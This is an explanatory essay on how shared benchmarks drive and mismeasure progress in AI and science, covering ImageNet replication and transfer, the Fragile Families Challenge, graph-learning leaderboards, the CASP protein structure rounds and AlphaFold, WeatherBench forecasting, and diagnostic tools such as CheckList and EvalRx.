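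The drop in scores depended on small details of how people chose the photographs. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test, all with correct labels, that differed in how many workers had agreed that a picture matched its label. Compared with their scores on the original test, the models scored 11.8 points lower on one version and 2.1 points higher on another. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

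Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found that even the version that best matched the original was harder than it looked. They compare the problem to sorting coins. If we flip each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keep the ones that land heads every time, those coins will look two-headed until we flip them again. Recht and colleagues had asked only about ten workers about each picture, so some unclear pictures got high agreement by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers, agreement was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 of the 11.7 lost points remained unexplained.

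The correction makes the models look less fragile, but their scores still don't carry over from one test to another. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar et al., 2020) found that people did equally well on the old and new tests, while every model did worse on the new one. A model could therefore match human accuracy on one set of photographs and fall short of it on a slightly different set.

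### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

A method that wins on ImageNet is more valuable if it also works on other images. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 networks on 12 other datasets, including pictures of food, birds, cars and textures. When they took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on the new data, a practice called fine-tuning, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new task was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. When they trained the same designs from scratch on the new data, the correlation fell to 0.55. The drop was mostly due to the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, where the correlation was only 0.29, compared with 0.86 on the larger ones.

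ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on other tasks when Kornblith and colleagues retrained all the networks in the same way. It no longer predicted much when they used versions that developers had already released, kept them fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. The cause was a handful of training settings. When the networks were kept fixed, these settings lowered accuracy on other tasks by as much as the whole difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. They changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, so developers who looked only at that score had no way to notice the loss.

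Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot* to test whether the same methods would have won on a dataset very different from ImageNet. They excluded ImageNet's categories and matched images to new ones automatically, by comparing each image's web caption with a dictionary definition. Nobody checked the labels. The dataset is so noisy that the best network scores about 50%, against about 85% on ImageNet.

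They trained the six designs on it, from AlexNet to a 2022 network called ConvNeXt, with equal budgets for adjusting their settings. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet and improved on their predecessors by about the same proportion. This is strong evidence that the winners did not depend on ImageNet's peculiarities. But all six designs came out of work on ImageNet. The experiment shows that a different contest would have ranked them the same way, but it leaves open whether that contest would have led researchers to invent them, or something better.

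The evidence weakens as the images become more specialised. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 networks on six datasets that organisations had collected for a practical purpose. Designs newer than VGG (2014) brought little or no improvement on four of them: diabetic eye disease, skin cancer, diseased cassava leaves and satellite images. Among the better networks, one extra point on ImageNet went with at most about 0.05 of a point on these four tasks. The gains were larger for identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras (0.11) and proteins in cells (0.29).

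The eye-disease task still had room for improvement. It was scored by agreement with clinicians, with 1 being perfect. The network ResNet-50 reached 0.896 after Fang and colleagues improved its training, and the deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890. The winners of a public contest on the same data reached 0.936. They added 88,702 images from an earlier contest, altered the training pictures to create more variety, and combined several networks, steps that did not require a better ImageNet design.

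Fang and colleagues also noticed that all 12 datasets in the earlier study came from the web, as ImageNet did. Progress on a general test seems to carry over well to data from similar sources, but much less reliably to retinal or satellite images. This is one of the best arguments for domain benchmarks, since researchers who compete on a hospital's images have a reason to find improvements that work on those images.

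*Position* points out that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, but developers train today's language models on different and often undisclosed text. Hardt compares this to an exam for which one student has crammed and a better student has not. He suggests giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. He also warns that when a benchmark averages many different tasks, adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the strongest. ImageNet's record therefore does not establish the credibility of broad suites of professional tasks, such as GDPx.

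### When a shared test brings little progress

In 2017 sociologists ran an ImageNet-style competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, to predict life outcomes. It used a survey of more than 4,200 American families, many headed by unmarried parents in large cities, who had been interviewed six times over 15 years. Entrants received data from the earlier interviews and had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades, perseverance and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The outcome data came from a round of interviews that was not yet public, so nobody could have trained on them.

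The organisers received 160 submissions, ranging from standard statistical methods to machine learning. The best R² scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job. Simple models with a few variables often did as well as complicated ones.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's account suggests two reasons why the usual process gave researchers little to build on. There was no clear winner to copy, since the top model for grades changed more than half the time when researchers redrew the test sample at random. The training data were also thin, with about three times as many recorded features (12,942) as families (4,242).

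Some of the information that mattered was missing from the data. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. One girl had done better than expected because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. Other children's lives had changed after the interviewers' last visit. Competition can help entrants make the best use of the data they have, but it cannot supply information that was never collected.

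On the same scale, a study of Americans in their 40s reached 0.53 for hourly wages, so the challenge's result doesn't prove that lives are unpredictable. But it is a useful warning for governments, which use similar predictions to decide who gets help. They should expect low accuracy for young people in poor families, whatever method they buy.

Graph learning, which makes predictions about networks such as molecules or linked web pages, has many methods and benchmarks, but researchers have often compared the methods badly. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Several older datasets, such as Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin, are small, and some of their test data leaked into training. They also don't test what researchers use them to test, since a plain neural network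 that ignores the links often does as well as a method designed to use them. On Cornell, the best plain network known today beats every graph method in 57.3% of the papers that report results on that dataset.

These datasets are nevertheless gaining users. Ritzert tracked five groups of datasets, and 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers that used any of them used the group containing Texas and Cornell. To compare a new method with earlier ones, a researcher has to use the data on which the earlier ones have scores, so a bad test can survive because it is already popular.

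Many of the comparisons were also unfair. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly worse than it had in an earlier paper. Inventors have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals, so a new method can appear to win only because it was tuned more carefully. In 38.5% of cases, using the better published score closed at least half of the gap between the older method and the record.

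Ritzert's automatic extraction sometimes combines results from slightly different test procedures, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the problem was smaller on the Open Graph Benchmark, whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard. Comparable results apparently require both a shared dataset and someone to keep a record of the best result for each method.

### Measuring what a benchmark causes

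Error rates on a shared test can fall for reasons other than competition. AlexNet needed graphics processors and a great deal of labelled data as well as a contest to win. ImageNet supplied the data, which were useful even to people who ignored the contest. In the experiments by Kornblith and colleagues, networks that had first trained on ImageNet beat networks trained from scratch in 189 of 192 comparisons. A new benchmark that offers only test questions does not supply training data, so it will probably achieve less than ImageNet did.

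Comparing fields is no easier. Machine learning has done best in fields that adopted shared tests, but answers in those fields are also easy to mark, and a task with clear right answers may be easier for a machine to learn with or without a shared test.

In 2010 the research institute RTI International tried to quantify this effect for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started in 1992. TREC participants run their search systems on the same documents and queries, and human assessors judge whether the results are relevant. RTI estimated that every dollar spent on TREC had brought researchers about three to five dollars in benefits. The estimate relied heavily on a survey that asked people in the field how valuable TREC's resources were to them.

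This design measures savings well, because a search company can estimate fairly well what it would have cost to build its own test collection and pay its own assessors. It provides much weaker evidence that TREC made search engines better, because nobody has seen how search would have developed without TREC, and participants may well overrate the programme. A more convincing study would compare similar research problems that acquired shared tests at different times, and check whether progress sped up after each test arrived. Even this would be open to doubt if organisers tend to launch tests when a field is about to improve quickly anyway.

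ImageNot is closer to an experiment, since Salaudeen and Hardt changed the dataset and held the designs and the tuning budget fixed. But it addresses the narrower question of whether ImageNet in particular was necessary. Overall, there is strong evidence that ImageNet competition selected better methods, but mostly circumstantial evidence that those methods would have arrived later without it.

### Does competition narrow a field?

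The main objection to the iron rule is that it makes research too uniform. In 2024 the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argued that benchmarking had turned AI research into an "epistemic monoculture". In their account, a clear measure of progress helped the field absorb new people quickly but discouraged exploration of approaches other than ever-larger neural networks. An earlier study by Koch and colleagues, cited by Freiesleben and Zezulka, found that research increasingly concentrates on a few datasets from a few powerful institutions.

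Dehghani and colleagues add that luck plays a part in which methods win, which they call the benchmark lottery. Their main example is SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks. They used the scores of 55 models to recalculate the ranking for each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first, depending on the set, and the top three changed almost every time. If SuperGLUE's designers had chosen other reasonable tasks, researchers might have spent the following years improving a different model.

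The choice of tasks can also favour a whole family of methods. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks require a system to compare two pieces of text. This suits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because it can relate every word in one text to every word in the other. Once a design is popular, researchers copy it, tune it, share code for it and build on it, so a new approach has to beat years of refinements on its first attempt.

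Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in a different paper also shortened to *Position*, objects that the arrangement also favours rich laboratories. Downloading a test costs little, but setting a record may now take large models and many people. Diaz-Rodriguez would rather have researchers state an idea, say what pattern it predicts in real systems, and run a small experiment to look for it. For example, mixup trains a network on blends of two pictures. If it works as its inventors believe, the network's answer should change smoothly as one picture fades into another, and a small laboratory can check that without setting a record.

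Hardt accepts most of these criticisms, including that fixed tests encourage narrow goals, that researchers exploit flaws in the data, and that benchmarks give large technology companies an advantage. He argues that competition has worked anyway, and that the stable rankings of image classifiers show that years of work on one dataset were not wasted on its quirks. The SuperGLUE result is consistent with this, because it concerns averages over several tasks, where Hardt expects rankings to be unstable.

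His reply is less effective against the complaint about neglected ideas. The history of neural networks supports both sides. The field neglected them for years, as the critics say, but a single contest result in 2012 changed many minds, which might have taken much longer if the field had relied on argument. Competition rewards an unpopular idea as soon as it can win, but does nothing to support it before then. That support has to come from funders and reviewers willing to back work with a mediocre score.

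Dehghani and colleagues also want to keep shared tests, which they credit with much of the progress in AI. They recommend clearer guidelines for choosing tasks, routine checks of whether a lead is statistically significant, and "living" benchmarks that change over time so that an early winner's advantage doesn't last indefinitely.

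## Tests that renew themselves: protein structure and weather

The organisers of CASP, the protein structure challenge, have set new questions every two years since 1994. They collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just worked out or are about to, and researchers predict those structures before anyone publishes them. Scientists call this blind prediction, and it prevents competitors from training or tuning their systems on the answers. Weather forecasts can be tested the same way without an organiser, because nobody knows next week's weather in advance. In both fields, AI systems had large public archives to learn from and caught up with much older methods.

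### How a round of CASP works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which it needs to function. Reading the sequence of amino acids is easy, but finding the shape takes slow experiments, such as firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, and these sometimes fail. Because the sequence determines the shape, biologists have tried for half a century to compute the shape from the sequence.

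By the early 1990s, people had claimed several times to have solved protein structure prediction. Feenstra and Abeln (2017), in *Structural Bioinformatics*, explain that the claims were unreliable because developers tested their programs on structures from the same databases the programs had learned from. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, call this "postdiction" and add that the methods did much worse in real use. A group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland started CASP to find out how good the methods really were.

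Each round begins with laboratories that offer unpublished structures and agree to keep them out of papers, preprints and conference talks until the predictions are in. The organisers publish only the sequences, one after another over several months. Automatic servers typically have three days for each target, and groups of human experts have three weeks. A group can submit up to five models and says which it considers best. Independent assessors, who know the groups only by number, then compare the models with the experimental structures. Under the rules of CASP (2026), assessors may not compete in the part of the experiment they assess. Groups have to describe their methods to get a talk at the closing conference, so winning ideas spread quickly.

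CASP depends on donated structures. According to CASP, laboratories supplied 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds, or about 80 a round, while ImageNet's test contained thousands of photographs. The targets also don't always stay secret. In 2024 one set consisted of 25 drug-like molecules bound to a coronavirus protein. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* (Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) reports that five of these had been in a public database well before the deadline. The assessors learned this only after the conference, then removed the five targets and recalculated the results.

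### The GDT_TS score

To score a model, a program lays it over the experimental structure and measures how far each amino acid is from its true position. It then works out what percentage of them are within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), within 2, within 4 and within 8. The score, GDT_TS, is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

A model with 40% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 75.

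Root-mean-square distance, a kind of average error that CASP's organisers could have used instead of GDT_TS, gives too much weight to a few large errors. For example, a model of a protein with 100 amino acids might place 95 of them within half an ångström of their true positions but put a loop of the other five 20 ångströms away. Its root-mean-square distance would be about 4.5 ångströms, the same as that of a model that put every amino acid 4.5 ångströms out of place. GDT_TS would give the first model 95 and the second 25.

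Lupas and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, give a rough guide to the scores. A score around 20 means a largely random model, around 50 a correct overall fold, and around 70 a model that is also accurate locally. Above 80 the details are increasingly correct, and above 95 a model is as accurate as one built from experimental data. The score uses one atom per amino acid, so it doesn't measure whether the side chains are placed correctly, which can matter a great deal in drug design.

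### From near-random models to AlphaFold

In the first round, in 1994, predictions for proteins without a known relative were essentially random. The reliable method was to find a related protein of known structure, called a template, and copy its shape. After the second round, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and one assessor said that predictions no longer always failed.

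Scores improved until 2002 as better search tools found more distant relatives. According to Lupas and colleagues, overall progress then largely stalled until 2016. Sosnick (2023), in *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker*, also describes a plateau by 2014, once the results are corrected for the growing number of known structures. The correction is needed because the same method scores higher when the database has more templates.

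The solution came from evolutionary data. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to occur with a mutation in the other that preserves the fit. Researchers can align the sequences of related proteins from many species, look for positions that change together, and infer which parts of the chain are close. For years this worked badly because two positions could appear directly linked when each was linked only to a third. From about 2010, new statistical methods considered all pairs at once and could separate direct links from indirect ones. In 2017 researchers showed that neural networks could extract better contact maps, and even estimates of distances, from the same alignments.

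In 2018 the leading groups all used such networks, and the best scores on the hardest targets rose from around 40 to over 60. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a newcomer, came first, but it had the best model for only about a third of the targets. It predicted distances and then searched for a shape that fitted them. DeepMind rebuilt it as AlphaFold2, which went from sequence to structure in a single network, so that training could improve the final shape directly. In 2020 AlphaFold2's median GDT_TS was 92.4. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models were below 60.

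The jump was so large that the assessors wondered about fraud. At an online meeting in August 2020 one of them, Nick Grishin, said that the group they knew as number 427 was either close to solving the problem or had cheated somehow. Lupas and colleagues had tried for almost a decade to determine the structure of a membrane protein from X-ray data. Such data can be solved with a sufficiently accurate starting model, and nobody could have looked up the structure because it was still unknown. They solved it readily with group 427's models. The other groups' models had the right overall fold but too many local errors to help.

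This is better evidence than most benchmarks can offer, because the test's design ruled out memorisation and the extra check showed that the score reflected something working biologists needed.

### What the organisers changed after 2020

By the next round, CASP's organisers had dropped three categories: contact prediction, refinement (improving a rough model), and judging the accuracy of other people's models of single proteins. Contact prediction was the intermediate step that had led to the breakthrough, but a system such as AlphaFold2 no longer needed it as a separate product. *New prediction categories in CASP15* (Kryshtafovych, Antczak and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers consulted advisers, surveyed the field and added four categories: RNA structures, small molecules bound to proteins, the accuracy of models of complexes, and proteins that take several shapes.

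Protein complexes, in which two or more chains fit together, had been a separate category since 2014 and were the main success of 2022. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, count a target as successful if at least one submitted model scores above 0.5 on each of four measures. The share of successful targets rose from 31% in 2020 to 90% in 2022. Between the two rounds, DeepMind released a version of AlphaFold trained on complexes, and most groups built their entries around it.

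In 2024 the organisers made the old categories harder by holding back information. Groups normally learn how many copies of each chain a complex contains, but a biologist studying a new complex may not know that. In a new opening phase, groups had to predict these numbers, and many were right for about 70% of the targets, usually by looking at related complexes. In another phase the organisers gave every group about 8,000 ready-made models of each target, so that groups without large computers could compete at picking the best one.

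The drawback of changing the targets is that each set may be easier or harder than the last. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of the 2024 gain on complexes came from easier targets. Assessors can partly correct for this by running an older system on the new targets, as they did with AlphaFold2 in 2024. A group that only matched AlphaFold2 had made no progress, whatever its score.

### Why some scores stopped rising in 2024

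In the 2024 round, CASP16, 110 research groups from 22 countries made predictions for 101 targets. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* and conclude that progress seems to have stalled. However, the scores had stalled at very different levels.

| Category | Result in 2024 | What limits it |
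|---|---|---|
| **Single proteins** | Median GDT_TS of the best models above 90, almost unchanged since 2022 | Probably the precision of the experiments |
| **Protein complexes** | Median score of about 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between chains | Room to improve, especially for antibodies |
| **Position of a drug-like molecule** | Median error just over 1 ångström for AlphaFold 3 | Occasional large errors |
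| **Strength of a molecule's binding** | Rank correlation with experiment of 0.42 at best, against a ceiling of about 0.73 | Unreliable even when groups have the true structure |
| **RNA** | Poor without a related known structure | Probably a shortage of training data |

Predictions of single proteins stopped improving because there was little left to gain. Experimental structures contain errors, so even a perfect prediction would not match one exactly. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that predictions agreed less well with experimental structures of poorer quality, which suggests that experimental error causes some of the remaining disagreement. For three targets, the predictions were good enough for an assessor to suggest improvements to the experimental structure. AlphaFold 3, released just as the round began, hardly raised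 the top scores but reduced the number of bad predictions.

This is good evidence of a ceiling, but nobody measured it directly, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues say only that agreement is "likely" as high as it can be. The best way to measure the ceiling would be to have two laboratories determine the same structure independently and compare the results. The assessors had a similar comparison for a different task, predicting the water and ions around an RNA molecule. Two independent experiments showed how much agreement was possible, and the predictions were well below that level.

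A few single proteins are still hard to predict. In one case, experimenters used a shortened piece of a virus protein, and cutting it seems to have changed its shape, but most models showed the piece roughly as it would look in the whole protein. Predictions are also worse for large proteins. Of the 21 targets whose best model scored below 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

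The curve flattens at a lower level for complexes. One reason is that an antibody and the virus it attacks have not evolved together over millions of years, so their sequences lack the paired mutations that AlphaFold depends on. The 2024 round had eight complexes of this kind. The best group on them, kozakovvajda, started from a traditional method that fits two shapes together according to physical rules, and it succeeded on over 60% of them. With only eight targets, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths. The organisers treated the result as a lead to follow up.

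Some of the strongest developers also stay away. DeepMind did not enter in 2024, so a Swedish researcher, Arne Elofsson, submitted predictions from its public AlphaFold 3 server. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) lists three other well-known systems that did not take part in predicting complexes, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai and Boltz, and warns that no blind test supports the claims about their accuracy.

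### RNA and the limits of a test without data

RNA is a chain of four kinds of units called bases, and many RNA molecules fold into working shapes, as proteins do. Researchers had run a blind contest for predicting these shapes, RNA-Puzzles, since 2010, with around ten regular participants. Adding RNA to CASP in 2022 attracted more groups, bringing the number to 25. By 2024 the test had 42 targets, up from 12.

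The predictions did not improve. In 2024 AlphaFold 3 did worse than the best group, which combined a traditional physical method with deep learning. When no template existed, almost every submission was poor. The models usually got the standard base pairs that hold a double helix together right, but they mostly missed the less common pairs that determine how the helices pack against each other. For one target, the closest model reproduced almost all of the standard pairs but none of the six unusual ones.

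Getting the standard pairs right is therefore not enough. In 2022 one model of a small RNA reproduced every standard pair but had an error of 9.9 ångströms. Another missed 7% of the standard pairs but found 39% of the unusual interactions, and its error was only 2.25 ångströms. A contest scored on standard pairs alone would have ranked the less accurate model higher.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason for the failure is the lack of known RNA structures to learn from. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of molecular structures, held about 214,000 entries at the end of 2023, and those containing only RNA made up less than 1%, according to a later version of *Accurate RNA 3D structure prediction using a language model-based deep learning approach* (2022). The archive added only 116 of these in 2024. At that rate, doubling their number could take up to 18 years. Kryshtafovych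 and colleagues also allow that RNA may be a harder problem, since its units interact differently. CASP's results can't distinguish between these explanations, because either would lead to poor scores.

A blind test can protect a field from false confidence even without training data. Developers had claimed that deep learning had solved the structures of RNA and DNA. The 2024 round and a later contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, showed that the new methods were usually no better than the old ones. The Kaggle contest produced some progress, but *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* describes a growing role for methods that find and reuse known structures, which do well only if somebody has already solved a related molecule. Miao (2026), in *RNA Puzzles*, argues that the contest is now most useful for showing which kinds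 of molecule the programs still get wrong, and less useful for ranking entrants.

Funders can also use the poor scores to decide what to pay for. More experimental structures would help, though they are expensive. A cheaper option is to run existing programs on many RNA sequences and add the predictions that look most reliable to the training data. This has worked in other areas, but a system trained on its own predictions may learn its own mistakes, and RNA programs currently make many.

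### CASP17 and the search for hard targets

The organisers designed the 2026 round, CASP17, around the failures of 2024. They mainly wanted breakthroughs "where deep learning has yet to deliver", particularly where success would be useful. They gave complexes of antibodies and other immune molecules their own category and kept RNA and drug-like molecules. Among ordinary proteins, they looked for large ones, ones embedded in cell membranes and ones with few known relatives. In an interim count, CASP listed 269 registered groups and 35 RNA targets.

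The call for targets gives laboratories a rule of thumb that a protein AlphaFold 3 predicts well is probably not worth submitting, but "If it struggles, we want it." This makes good use of scarce donations. But like any test that drops solved tasks, it puts the system used as the filter, here AlphaFold 3, at a disadvantage. The 2024 results are therefore more useful for choosing a program for everyday work, and the 2026 results for finding a problem to work on.

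Results began to appear as the conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 杨 (2026) report that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, immune complexes, and predicting how many copies of each chain a complex contains. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and then picks the most promising structure. This is a sensible response to the problems seen in 2024, when no single method was best on every target and most groups were bad at recognising their own best model.

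The report ranks teams but gives no accuracy scores. The winner on immune complexes might have predicted most of them correctly or only a few, and CASP17 was meant to find out which. First place also does not show that the winning method was new, since a team can win by combining other people's programs well. Readers will need the assessors' papers to settle both questions.

### How much credit does CASP deserve?

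AlphaFold, the usual example of what a good benchmark can do, also had other causes. Sosnick, who co-supervised the doctorate of AlphaFold's co-developer John Jumper, reports that protein folding appealed to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, because it was a huge search problem, the Protein Data Bank offered more than 100,000 structures to learn from, and success was easy to measure. CASP contributed mainly to the last of these.

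The case for crediting the databases is strong. AlphaFold2's accuracy fell noticeably when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, whereas removing any one of its other components usually made only a small difference. Laboratories had deposited the structures over decades, at a public cost that Lupas and colleagues put at many billions of dollars, and sequencing projects had added millions of sequences. CASP ran for most of that time, yet progress nearly stalled for about fourteen years, so a well-designed test was clearly not enough, and RNA now offers a second example.

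More recent evidence also points to the databases. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general-purpose AI agents that write and run their own code to predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without it.

CASP's share of the credit is harder to measure. DeepMind could have tested AlphaFold without it, by holding back the most recently published structures. But researchers had heard the problem declared solved several times and had good reason to distrust a developer's own test, and CASP let outsiders confirm the result within months. The 2018 round also gave researchers a reason to change direction. After it, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi proposed training a single network from sequence to structure, which became an important part of AlphaFold2's success. It seems that the databases made the breakthrough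 possible and that CASP made it easier to recognise and quicker to believe. We can only guess whether CASP also made the breakthrough come sooner, as with TREC and search engines.

### Weather forecasting, where every day is a new test

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the world's most accurate forecasting systems. Supercomputers divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics for each cell, step by step into the future. For decades, forecasters have compared such forecasts with the weather that followed, and each day brings new observations to test them against.

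The centre also keeps an archive called ERA5, which reconstructs the state of the atmosphere hour by hour since 1940 from past observations and a physical model. It does for weather what the Protein Data Bank did for proteins. In 2020 Stephan Rasp, Peter Dueben and colleagues turned part of it into a benchmark, *WeatherBench*. Systems had to predict two quantities three and five days ahead: temperature about a mile above the ground, and the height at which air pressure falls to half its usual value at sea level, which shows where the large weather systems are. The test data came from 2017 and 2018. *WeatherBench* also included scores for ECMWF's own forecasts and for very simple ones, such as the average for the time of year, so that newcomers could see how far they had to go.

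The simple neural network in the original paper beat the seasonal average, but at three days its error on the pressure measure was about four times that of ECMWF's model. A year later Rasp and Nils Thuerey matched a coarse physical model by first training a larger network on climate simulations. In late 2022 Huawei researchers announced Pangu-Weather, which had a five-day error of 297 on the same measure, compared with 334 for ECMWF's main forecast. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in *Science* in 2023, was more accurate than that forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of quantity, altitude and lead time, and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

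WeatherBench's error score had a serious weakness, though, because it rewarded blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit town A or town B with winds of 100 km/h, leaving the other town calm. A forecast of 100 for A and 0 for B is perfect half the time and wrong by 100 in both towns the other half, so its total squared error averages 10,000. A forecast of 50 for both towns is always wrong by 50 in each, for a total of 5,000. The second forecast has half the error, although neither town will get a wind of 50. A network trained to reduce squared error therefore learns to blur its forecasts, especially several days ahead, when the future is uncertain.

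*WeatherBench 2*, published by Rasp, Stephan Hoyer and colleagues in 2023, dealt with this by measuring how much fine detail a forecast keeps and by scoring forecasts that give probabilities. It also moved the main test year to 2020. By the end of 2024, DeepMind's GenCast, which produces many possible forecasts instead of one average, had beaten ECMWF's probability forecasts on 97% of 1,320 targets.

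WeatherBench is a fixed archive, and developers can check their scores on the test year as often as they like. Running the systems live protects against tuning to that year. ECMWF researchers led by Zied Ben Bouallègue brought the comparison closer to daily forecasting by starting Pangu-Weather from the same initial conditions as the centre's own model, since a real forecast can't begin from an archive that only becomes available later. They also checked its output against weather station readings, because ERA5 is partly the product of a physical model, and a network trained on it might reproduce that model's errors and still score well.

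Pangu-Weather performed well overall, including on extremes of temperature and wind. But its forecasts were too smooth, its systematic errors grew with time, and it underestimated the strength of tropical cyclones. Andrew Charlton-Perez and colleagues found a similar problem when Storm Ciarán hit north-west Europe in November 2023. Four learned models predicted the storm's path and general structure about as well as the physical models, but they underestimated its strongest winds. Such mistakes barely change an error averaged over the whole globe, although the strongest winds cause most of the damage.

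ECMWF ran its own learned model, AIFS, experimentally for more than a year before making it an official product on 25 February 2025. The centre reported gains of up to 20% over physical models on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and said a forecast used about a thousandth of the energy. In July it released a version that gives probabilities.

Forecasts of rare events remain hard to test, even with new data every day. Roughly 85 tropical cyclones form worldwide each year, and only a few strengthen suddenly near a coast. A forecasting centre can therefore learn within weeks that a model predicts ordinary temperatures well, but may wait years for enough evidence on the storms that matter most. ECMWF still runs its physical model alongside AIFS. The physical model has a finer grid and supplies the starting conditions for both, and if the two disagree about a dangerous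 storm, forecasters have a reason to look more closely.

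## How a score is broken down into faults that developers can fix

Global error scores barely reflected the AI weather models' mistakes in forecasting Storm Ciarán's strongest winds. In other fields too, an average score can show developers that a system needs work without showing what kind.

Version B of the contract-review system scores 74 whether most of its 52 mistakes are false alarms or missed risks. Its engineers should make it less cautious if most are false alarms, but if most are missed risks, that change would make it miss even more.

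An average score also doesn't show why a repair failed. *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a test of AI agents that build training data for other models, lists several reasons why new data might not raise a score. For example, the developers may have misjudged the weakness, the examples may not have taught the intended skill, or the answer format may not have matched the test. Each problem needs a different correction.

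### GLUE's diagnostic set and CheckList

GLUE, a benchmark published in 2018 by Alex Wang and colleagues, included a diagnostic set of about 1,100 sentence pairs alongside its scored tasks. For each pair, a system had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The pairs were labelled with the features of language they tested, such as double negation or words like "all" and "some", so researchers could see which kinds of sentence a system misread. The best of the original systems scored 28 on the set, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Wang and colleagues left the set out of GLUE's overall score because they had chosen the sentences to be revealing rather than typical, and SuperGLUE later kept the set.

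In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues borrowed a method from software engineering, where programmers test each function of a program separately. Their CheckList is a grid with a row for each ability, such as handling negation or names, and a column for each of three types of test. The first type uses simple cases with an obvious answer. The second checks that the system's prediction stays the same after a change that should not affect it, such as replacing one city with another in an airline review. The third checks that a change shifts the prediction in the expected direction.

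A team in charge of a commercial system for detecting positive and negative opinions found new bugs with CheckList, even though it had already tested the system extensively. In a separate trial, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people who did not. CheckList shows that a fault exists but not how often customers will run into it, since a system may fail every test of a kind of sentence that hardly anybody writes.

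### The diagnostic loop

*AutoDataBench* (2026) describes how data teams at AI companies do this work. They run the model on a benchmark, read the transcripts, write new training tasks that target its failures, and check each task's difficulty and quality. A careful team also states the suspected cause of a failure as a claim that could be proved false, and retests the repaired system on new items.

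Suppose the engineers working on version B sort its 52 mistakes by type of clause. Of the 200 clauses, 30 use a term that the contract defines on another page. B gets 18 of those 30 wrong, but only 34 of the other 170. The engineers suspect that B gets the 18 wrong because it reads each clause without the definition. They can test this by pasting the definitions in. If they are right, most of the 18 mistakes should disappear and the other 34 should stay. If the 18 remain, B probably can't use the definitions even when it has them, and the engineers need a different fix.

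Retesting B on the same 52 clauses would make almost any repair look good, because B's answers vary from run to run and even an unchanged B would get some of those clauses right the next time. The engineers also need to retest clauses that B used to get right, since the extra text may cause new errors.

Searching for patterns has a risk of its own. If the engineers compare 40 types of clause, none of which is really harder for B, and use the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, there is an 87% chance that at least one type will look like a weakness. (This assumes that the 40 comparisons are independent.)

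*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces an AI agent that runs the whole loop with safeguards against these errors. The agent first sets aside some labelled cases. It then looks for patterns in the remaining cases and writes down a suspected cause, the direction of the effect it expects and the smallest effect that would count. It cannot change this prediction once testing begins, and the test becomes stricter the more patterns it has examined. If the evidence supports the cause, the agent tries the least invasive repair first, such as rewording the instructions. More invasive repairs include adding tools around the model and adjusting its internal calculations as it runs. Retraining comes last and needs a person's approval. Finally, the agent compares the repaired and original systems on the cases it set aside.

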